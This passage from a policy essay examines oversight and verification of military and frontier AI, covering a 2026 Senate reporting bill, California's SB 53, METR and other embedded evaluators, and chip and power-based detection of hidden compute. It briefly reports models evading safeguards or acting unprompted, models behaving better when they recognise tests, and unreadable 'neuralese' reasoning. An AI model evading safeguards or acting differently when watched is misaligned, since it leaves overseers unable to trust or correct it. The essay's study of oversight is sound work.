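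Governments also disagree about which weapons to discuss. China's proposed definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons includes the ability to learn and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise this kind of definition because it leaves out most weapons that armies have or will soon have. They would apply stricter oversight to any system that depends on modern AI and helps select targets or use force, even if a person makes the final decision.

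### What outsiders know about China

China's armed forces say they want to fight "intelligentized" wars, in which AI helps with everything from intelligence to command, but their individual projects are harder to follow. Researchers have learned about some from scientific papers, arms exhibitions and public requests for bids. In 2024 Chinese scientists, including some from a military academy, described ChatBIT, a model for military questions built from Meta's freely available Llama. Analysts at Georgetown University later studied more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many of the suppliers were civilian companies and universities.

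These sources show how much outsiders can learn without inspections. They also give a biased picture, because the most sensitive projects are the least likely to have a published paper or an open request for bids. If analysts rely more on these requests, the Chinese military may publish fewer of them.

China's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, controls the armed forces on behalf of the Communist Party. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a military laboratory's internal work. The national legislature approves a total defence budget but does not publicly question officials about secret programmes, and China has no known equivalent of GAO's report.

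The Chinese Communist Party investigates its own officers. In July 2023 the department that buys military equipment asked the public for information about corruption in its contracts since 2017, and several senior figures have since lost their positions. These inquiries show that Chinese leaders can examine secret programmes when they want to. The concerns they have made public are bribery and loyalty, and outsiders do not know whether anyone with similar powers checks the safety of military AI.

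China's secrecy is a good reason to make any American duty to publish technical methods depend on what rivals do. But China gains no advantage when American officials are well supervised, so its secrecy does little to justify hiding information from Congress or leaving a safety office understaffed.

### Secret safety measures and the Senate bill

In the summer of 2026 the White House and AI companies began to develop safety measures for advanced models, some in secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that members of Congress had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the models that month. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

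Officials may have had good reasons to withhold some details. A company could train a model to pass a test if it knew the questions, and criminals could use a description of a model's weaknesses. Companies may also be more honest about their failures in private. But the public could safely know which dangers the tests cover and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework is demanding.

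*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the administration has generally preferred cooperation to regulation. The White House Accord added a voluntary promise by companies to hire outside auditors. Meanwhile, the government's own testing body has become less open. This body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a small division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

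Two senators have proposed firmer rules for the companies that supply the Pentagon. In October 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main provisions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to:

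- describe their security practices and say who has access to their models' weights and training
- disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious weaknesses or worrying model behaviour within seven days of realising that they matter.

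The bill comes closer to a regular disclosure duty for military AI than anything the United States has now. Its deadlines are much stricter than those of a six-monthly report, and it covers the behaviour of models as well as the security of buildings and computers. Banks emphasises spies and thieves inside the companies, while Gillibrand worries that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without sensible safeguards. Their cooperation suggests that reporting rules can win support from politicians who disagree about why AI is dangerous.

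However, the reports would go to the Pentagon, and only its contractors would have to file them. A government laboratory that trained its own model would be exempt, as would a specialist company with contracts worth $90 million. The Pentagon would also be judging reports about products it wants to use quickly. Its January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" fighting force and for models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. If a company reported that its model had evaded a safeguard, the Pentagon, as the customer, would still decide what to do next.

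## Periodic disclosure by AI companies and their outside assessors

A 2025 California law requires some of the companies that sell AI models to governments to report on their own risks. Several have also let outside researchers study unreleased models. Their experience gives some idea of how regular disclosure works when the developer has valuable secrets, though a company has fewer ways to keep secrets than a ministry does.

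### California's reporting law

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that they have 30 days to publish and justify any change to the framework. They must also publish a report on each new model that summarises their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

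The rule most like a periodic publication requirement concerns models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, according to a bill analysis from the state's legislature. This is a useful precedent because a military laboratory may never release its models, and a duty that began only at release would not cover them. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the public will get a yearly report on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed.

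California's SB 53 barely defines what a good disclosure contains. An analysis for the California State Assembly points out that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with weak safeguards could therefore comply by describing them accurately. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls "mere transparency" insufficient, but acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue threshold for a large developer.

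Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An exemption scheme could easily copy this rule. If a ministry had to keep the original, officials could later check whether the secrecy was justified.

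SB 53 has no general exemption for models built only for government, so a company that trained one would still have duties under the law if it met the thresholds. However, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could probably prevent some disclosures through its contract terms. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activities of the federal government. California could not apply the law to a federal laboratory that trained its own model, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government.

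### How METR wrote its Frontier Risk Report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The report assessed the risk of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI losing control of their models. The law firm Neal & Leroy helped METR negotiate the agreements behind the project (Neal & Leroy, 2026). None of the companies had a legal duty to take part.

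In *total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra describes the process she ran at METR. Her team had to structure its argument before seeing the evidence, then write a questionnaire in which every question was obviously relevant to the risk. Staff at each company passed the answers to lawyers and communications specialists, and METR received an official response. The companies could also redact anything they had shared. For several months, only a very small group inside METR could see and discuss all the material.

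This procedure worked for dangers that METR already knew about. METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in "neuralese" instead of readable words, and all four companies said theirs did not. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, because that question had no specific connection to the risk. Cotra thinks this left little chance of discovering dangers that nobody had thought of. A friend of hers compared the procedure to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

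The secrecy also delayed criticism. Once the redactions were complete and Cotra's team could talk to more people, they heard many new considerations and ways of thinking about the problem. Cotra wants much wider access, so she has a reason to stress these limits, but she is also admitting weaknesses in her own organisation's report. She would prefer the full public disclosure in the AI 2040 plan, but expects governments to settle for something more limited, with third-party auditors, and sees METR's work as a prototype.

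METR also had sources other than the questionnaire. Its progress report the following month took its examples of misbehaving AI agents from published documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests (METR, 2026). An oversight body for military AI would have fewer such sources, since a ministry publishes little about its models and does not sell them to anyone who could test them independently.

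*How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes the rules that keep METR's groups so small. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff avoid even confirming that they lack access to a model, because a few such answers would show which models they can access. During METR's first exercise inside a company, one employee spent three weeks concealing its progress from his own manager. These precautions make companies more willing to share secrets, but they can leave a reviewer who misunderstands something with nobody to ask.

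### Conclusions the public cannot check

METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. Its reviewers examined the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates AI research, including five passages omitted from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. An assessor that cannot punish a company can therefore still get it to improve a report, at least when the company cares about its reputation.

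The next report shows how a published summary can be accurate and still mislead. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, outsiders would have had much less reason to suspect this.

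On the same day in November, METR published its own study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Anthropic had let METR interview staff and had shown it forecasts, test scores for internal models, measurements from different stages of training, and figures for the compute each stage used. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is also the best reason a ministry has for hiding a training method.

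METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR had also kept the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Readers could therefore tell how much they were taking on trust, though they could not check the reasoning. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. Legislators could do this without making the evidence public, but they would need staff who understood it.

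### Assessors inside the companies

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that outside assessors need to work inside AI companies because testing a finished model is too late to catch some problems. Its example is a 2026 incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and began much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, also warns that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

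Outside assessors on short visits have found faults that the companies' own staff had missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, later found more at OpenAI. These results support Bostrom's expectation that outside scrutiny would help with safety. They also suggest that a few outsiders with good access can contribute something useful, which matters for a laboratory that could never admit thousands of them.

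In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised longer and deeper access for outside assessors. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The agreements that followed gave the assessors quite different terms.

| Assessor and host | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
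| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
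| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for examining a model's internal workings during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The assessors are meant to see that information and publish conclusions the public can rely on. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company cannot block METR's reports. The November study is a poor test of these terms, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, which is a broader right than the one it has described for the embedded team.

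OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot covering how well its models behave and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce accepts no payment for the work. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

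The pilot also bars Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This restriction would be serious in a military setting. It protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives managers some control over what their staff can reveal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

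NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers had warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential, so readers should at least learn why if the assessment proves inconclusive.

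Better access would not settle whether outside assessors are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its employees have friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of the companies' staff. Its public criticism of the February risk report shows that these ties do not always stop it from speaking out. But Gyges is right that an invited assessor is in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who has a legal right of access.

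### The auditors promised for December

The White House Accord, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, should lead to more outside assessment. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

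It is unclear how much access an auditor will need. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. If the pilot does meet them, six weeks with a few models might count as part of an audit. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who considers expertise and repeatable tests as important as access. Hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to publish the findings.

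### Would AI researchers support such duties?

In 2019, before AI companies became so powerful, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most wanted research institutions to review work for possible harms before publishing it. Respondents generally trusted scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and had little trust in national militaries. They strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less troubled by work on military logistics.

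These answers support an independent reviewer more than compulsory publication, since a review before publication can lead to more secrecy. About one in six of the people invited took part, and they had all published openly. Researchers who chose classified work may trust the armed forces more. Distrust could also make an oversight body harder to staff if the best reviewers did not want to work with a defence ministry.

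On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Any agreement on pace would require checking what laboratories were doing, so the letter suggests that many insiders might accept more scrutiny. But the signatories are not a random sample of AI employees, and they could support limits on speed without agreeing to publish results every six months.

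### The same terms in a military laboratory

The hypothetical military laboratory wants to hide a training method that makes its models' reasoning unreadable. It would reveal the method if it answered METR's question about neuralese truthfully. A fixed questionnaire would probably miss a second, unreported method, because reviewers would not know to ask about it. To find it, they would need to talk freely with the laboratory's eighty researchers.

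Apollo's terms would let the ministry refuse to confirm the second method if a researcher mentioned it. The oversight body could then publish that the ministry had refused, without revealing the method. Transluce's terms would be far worse, because the body could publish no results about any model the laboratory uses internally, and the laboratory uses all its models internally.

The right to disclose that material was redacted is probably the most useful term to copy. An oversight body could announce that it had granted an exemption and say whether its ruling depended on secret evidence, but a ministry might classify even that announcement. A company that dislikes a report can end the assessor's access, whereas a government can also prosecute people who reveal classified information. None of the companies' agreements shows whether an assessor would stay independent under that threat.

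Companies also have reasons to cooperate that a ministry lacks. A favourable report from a respected assessor helps them gain the trust of customers and regulators. A ministry's main customer is its own armed forces. It might welcome reviewers who found faults before an enemy did, but it would gain little from letting them publish.

Any body that held secrets from several laboratories would also become a target for foreign spies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A ministry would ask how a reviewer planned to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and might reasonably insist that the most sensitive material never leave the ministry's building.

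## Whether hidden projects can be found and violations punished

Governments might sign an agreement on AI research and then break it in secret. In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar McGinnis (2010) considered it infeasible to regulate harmful kinds of AI, and warned that holding back would "empower the worst nations on earth" because AI matters so much to military power. He wanted governments to fund safe AI instead. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the economist James Miller expected most countries to violate a treaty, because an AI programme needs much less infrastructure than a nuclear weapons programme, even though every country would be better off avoiding an arms race.

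Shulman and Armstrong (2011) accepted much of this. AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. They added that other countries can punish a nuclear violation after they discover it, but a country whose secret AI project had already succeeded might be too powerful to punish. However, they thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons.

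They all wrote before anyone trained a model on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Their objection is now weaker for large training runs, which need hardware that outsiders may be able to find, but it is still strong for new ideas, which a publication requirement mainly covers.

### Shulman's machine inspectors

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) offers an early answer to the problem of intrusive inspections. It concerns emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains, but the idea applies to other AI systems. Two rival countries would each supply software inspectors they trusted, which would work as a joint team. Anyone could read the program protecting the team from tampering, and each inspector could raise the alarm independently. The team's messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The team's operators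 would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, erasing any secrets they had seen.

The limit on messages is the main protection for secrets. If an inspector could send only "violation" or "no violation" once a month, it would send 12 yes-or-no answers a year, far too few to describe a training method or a weapon. A ministry could then let it read everything without revealing much.

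Today's language models can do part of this job. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* notes that AI companies routinely save logs of their experiments, and suggests that inspectors could have AI agents search the logs for possible violations. Scher proposes that an AI similarly review a laboratory's code and report only what inspectors need to know. The inspectors would have to be sure that the AI saw the right code every time and that the laboratory could not trick it into missing a violation. Both governments would also have to trust the same AI, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

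Machine inspectors could make thorough inspections safer for the country under inspection, but they don't answer Miller's objection, because an AI that reads a laboratory's files cannot find an undeclared laboratory. Shulman's own version would have covered hidden projects by monitoring every citizen for violations, which few governments or voters would accept.

### What each method of detection can reveal

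*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study based on published research and 18 expert interviews, looks for ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. It describes six "layers" of verification. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

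The technological layers mainly show what a known group of chips has been doing, and they need much more engineering before they could resist a determined government. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could start much sooner and might expose a hidden site, but the study describes their effectiveness as unclear. It lists satellite images as a supplement.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
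|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | The buyer's name does not show where the chips are or what they are running |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Small sites look like ordinary businesses |
| Electricity records | A heavy load that barely changes between day and night | The government under suspicion may control the records |
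| Inspections | The hardware, files and people at one site | Inspectors must know where to go and be able to enter |
| Intelligence | Purchases, hiring, plans and private communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A project's purpose and any results it has concealed | Somebody inside has to talk, or lie badly |

Chip records are the best place to start because so few companies make the essential parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. An agreement could therefore require new chips to be tracked from the factory to a monitored building. If that failed, governments could stop production.

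*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues that tracking chips is better than searching for data centres, because a developer can divide a training run among several sites. In its example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each replace a single site with 100,000. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government could afford it. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and according to the report, a state could probably hide it.

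Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, but they need a reason to take the risk. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If the violator is a ministry, there may be no penalty to share, so a fixed reward and asylum for the informant's family would make more sense.

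### How large a hidden cluster could be

A server with eight H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 130 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Few organisations could connect such a load without the power company, builders and neighbours noticing.

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million included about 1.1 million in the Chinese total and 3.4 million belonging to small companies or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

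A million chips is therefore a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the missing chips were all H100s, running them in one place would take about 1.3 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, so a single hidden site of that size is very unlikely. The same chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000, but nobody has shown that one government holds them all. Many are probably spread among small firms that are not running secret projects.

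The limit also covers only chips with no known owner, so it would not include chips that a defence ministry rented from a well-known company. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location either. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which used public sources, located only about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips.

What outsiders can see depends heavily on a project's size. The descriptions in the table below come from *How to Catch a GPU*, and the times follow from Parshall's assumption that an H100 performs about 800 trillion useful operations a second in training. California's reporting law begins to apply at a run of 10²⁶ operations.

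| H100s at one site | Rated power before cooling | What an outsider might notice | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A power supply and cooling plant that are difficult to hide | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 years |
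| 100 | 130 kilowatts | Very little, because the site fits in a 12-metre container | 40 years |

Satellites become much less useful for finding data centres below about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* bases this on one researcher's test of software that searches satellite images, which found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may do better than a single researcher with public images, or worse if a government is deliberately hiding the site. The paper concludes that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

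Small sites are harder to find, but they also accomplish less. A government with one hidden site of 1,000 chips would need four years for a training run that a large company could finish in days. This limit on small sites may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third of the previous year's level, four years from now the same site could train an equally capable model in less than three weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt is also growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, so after five years the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 megawatts.

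### Searching through electricity records

Parshall asks whether inspectors could find much smaller sites by their electricity use. The smallest site in his study has 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly 20 times as much as an average American home, so it would stand out on a residential street. A hidden site would have to be among buildings like the roughly 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States that use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

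Patterns of electricity use can narrow the search for hidden training sites. Most businesses use much less power at night, whereas a training run continues around the clock. In one set of measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load as steady as a training site's. In a national model of American buildings, the share was close to zero. There are about 492,000 buildings of that size, so inspectors would have to check nearly 4,000 innocent sites if the measured share is right, or fewer than ten if the modelled share is, and they could manage either number.

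Power companies have already found hidden loads this small. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the public power company. BC Hydro compared the electricity it sent into each neighbourhood with the amount recorded on its customers' meters, then looked for thieves where the totals did not match. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each using 20–40 kilowatts. The company eventually reduced theft by more than 80%.

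A more careful group could place its chips in larger businesses, where they would add little to total electricity use. Inspectors could not find them from power records alone, so Parshall calculates how many random inspections would be needed. He estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to conceal 16 chips, and that a run of 10²⁶ operations within two years would require chips at about 131 of them. A random visit would have a one in 1,800 chance of finding some. Inspectors would need about 5,300 visits to reduce the chance of missing every site to 5%. That is roughly 2,650 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 a year by the US workplace safety agency.

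Larger projects are easier to catch because they need more sites. Catching a run ten times as large would take about 270 visits a year, while catching one a tenth as large would take about 24,000, or 40,000 if the chips were in very large businesses. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every project site they visit. If they missed half of them, they would need about twice as many visits.

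The bigger problem for detecting military AI is that Parshall assumes inspectors can trust the electricity records and leaves out power generated off the grid. His method suits a government looking for a private group on its own territory. A government hiding its own laboratory could falsify the records or generate the power itself, and it would hardly let foreigners inspect its military bases at random. Parshall's results therefore do little to answer Miller's worry about governments.

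### Results that a laboratory leaves out

All these studies are about detecting computers, but a laboratory can break a publication requirement without hiding any. It could declare every chip, admit inspectors, and still leave its best idea out of its six-monthly report. It could also publish the idea without a detail needed to make it work, or delay the report until the result no longer mattered.

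Inspectors would rarely find a withheld idea by counting computing time. The small-scale innovations that Scher describes each took less than roughly 10²¹ operations, which is about 350 hours on one H100 by Parshall's assumptions. A military laboratory with 1,000 H100s would have almost 4.4 million chip-hours in six months. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of that time, the remaining 1% would be enough for more than 120 such projects.

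Hiding the idea would become harder once the laboratory tested or used it on a large scale. Scher suggests that inspectors, or an AI working for them, review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. He proposes this to catch banned research, but it would suit a publication requirement even better. The laboratory would have broken the rule if the code contained an important method that it had neither published nor received permission to withhold.

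Scher's other checks could help show whether the published record was complete. A laboratory could register its research plans before starting work, as drug companies do with clinical trials. The oversight body could then ask what had happened to any project that never produced a report. Often this would turn up nothing suspicious, because researchers abandon many projects that don't work. Registration would also miss unplanned discoveries.

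Outside researchers could try to catch misleading reports by reproducing the results. Suppose a ministry trained a model with 10,000 chips, but outsiders following its published method needed 20,000 to match the result in the same time. The ministry may have left something out, though the outsiders may also be less skilled. Scher proposes testing models for improvements that their developers cannot explain, but warns that researchers are still poor at predicting how changes in training affect a model's abilities. A suspicious score would justify further questions but would not prove cheating.

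A time-stamped repository of the laboratory's methods would help expose delays, especially if digital signatures made it hard to change old entries without leaving a trace. It would not help if the researchers did the work on an undeclared computer.

Outsiders can find signs of a secret project in what scientists stop publishing. Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of the American bomb project from missing papers on fission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency studies scientific literature as part of its work. Gaps in publication are less informative in AI because companies already keep many of their methods secret, and a leading researcher who stops publishing may simply have joined one of these companies.

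Interviews may be the best way to find an idea that exists only in a few people's heads. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, so fewer people know about each result and could report it. However, AI agents can leave detailed logs of their work, which inspectors could search much more thoroughly than a researcher's memory.

An oversight body could realistically check that a laboratory had disclosed the methods in its large training runs and reported on each registered project, but none of these measures would let it certify that a ministry had published everything important. A requirement limited to training methods and project reports would miss some discoveries, but inspectors would have a fair chance of enforcing it.

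### What other countries could do about a violation

*How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis when inspectors detect a violation and does not cover who would respond or how. The response would depend partly on what the country had done. Governments might take drastic action against a secret project to build superintelligence, but they are unlikely to bomb a laboratory for failing to publish a paper.

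If one country stops reporting, the mildest response is for the others to stop too. This works reasonably well when governments exchange confidential reports, because they can exclude the violator and keep sharing with everyone else. It works badly with public reports, because a country can withhold them from the violator only if it stops publishing altogether, which would also deprive its allies and its own citizens. If several countries did this, the scheme would end.

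MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty mentions sanctions and restrictions on assets. These would hurt a small country that depended on foreign trade, but the United States and China could both retaliate, and many countries would be reluctant to give up trade with either. Sanctions also take time to agree on and longer to have an effect.

Cutting off the supply of chips would be a more fitting punishment because it would directly slow the violator's AI programme. This is possible because few manufacturers make them. But the country would keep the chips it already had, so the punishment would take effect gradually. If it started with as much computing power as its rivals, and theirs doubled every year while its own stayed the same, it would still have half as much as they did after one year and an eighth after three.

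The threat is also weaker against a country that already faces such controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that by 2025 the United States was restricting exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. China has little reason to fear losing chips that it cannot legally buy. An offer to lift some restrictions in return for openness might achieve more. A permanent ban could instead encourage China to smuggle chips, build its own factories or put pressure on Taiwan.

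Sabotage and military force, the last resort in the MIRI draft, could act faster. An attack could destroy the chips, but not a training method the staff remembered or weights they had copied elsewhere. The targeted country might also be unable to tell whether a cyberattack on one laboratory was the start of a wider war. Miller feared that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike even if it expected retaliation to kill most of its population.

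Better detection could increase this danger if governments had not agreed on how to respond. A government that discovered a rival's hidden laboratory might feel it had to act before the project succeeded. It could also be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. An oversight body would need a way to test an accusation and let the accused country explain before anyone imposed a penalty.

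It is unclear who would enforce the rules against a great power. The permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto measures against themselves, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block the executive council. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for strict enforcement that makes cheating difficult and costly. If the United States or China cheated, enforcement would mostly depend on the other, perhaps with help from its allies. An international body could still publish its evidence, which might make it easier for those allies to act together and for legislators in the accused country to ask questions.

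### Whether imperfect detection can deter

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation to make cheating a bad bet. Parshall uses a standard condition from the theory of inspections, in which a violator gets some benefit if it escapes detection and suffers a penalty if it does not. Cheating is worthwhile only when

chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to hide research. Suppose hiding a modest improvement is worth 10 to a ministry, and getting caught would forfeit that gain and bring a penalty of 20. The ministry should report the improvement if it expects at least a one in three chance of detection. But if the secret were worth 380 and the penalty were the same, inspectors would need to catch 95% of violations. A publication requirement might therefore work for most research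 but fail for the few discoveries that governments consider decisive.

McGinnis and Miller's objection assumes that cheating is easy and worth the trouble. For routine research, even a partly effective oversight system can make cheating harder and less worthwhile. To avoid detection, a ministry would have to use fewer chips, spread them out and trust fewer people, which would slow its work. It might decide that a small advantage did not justify the delay.

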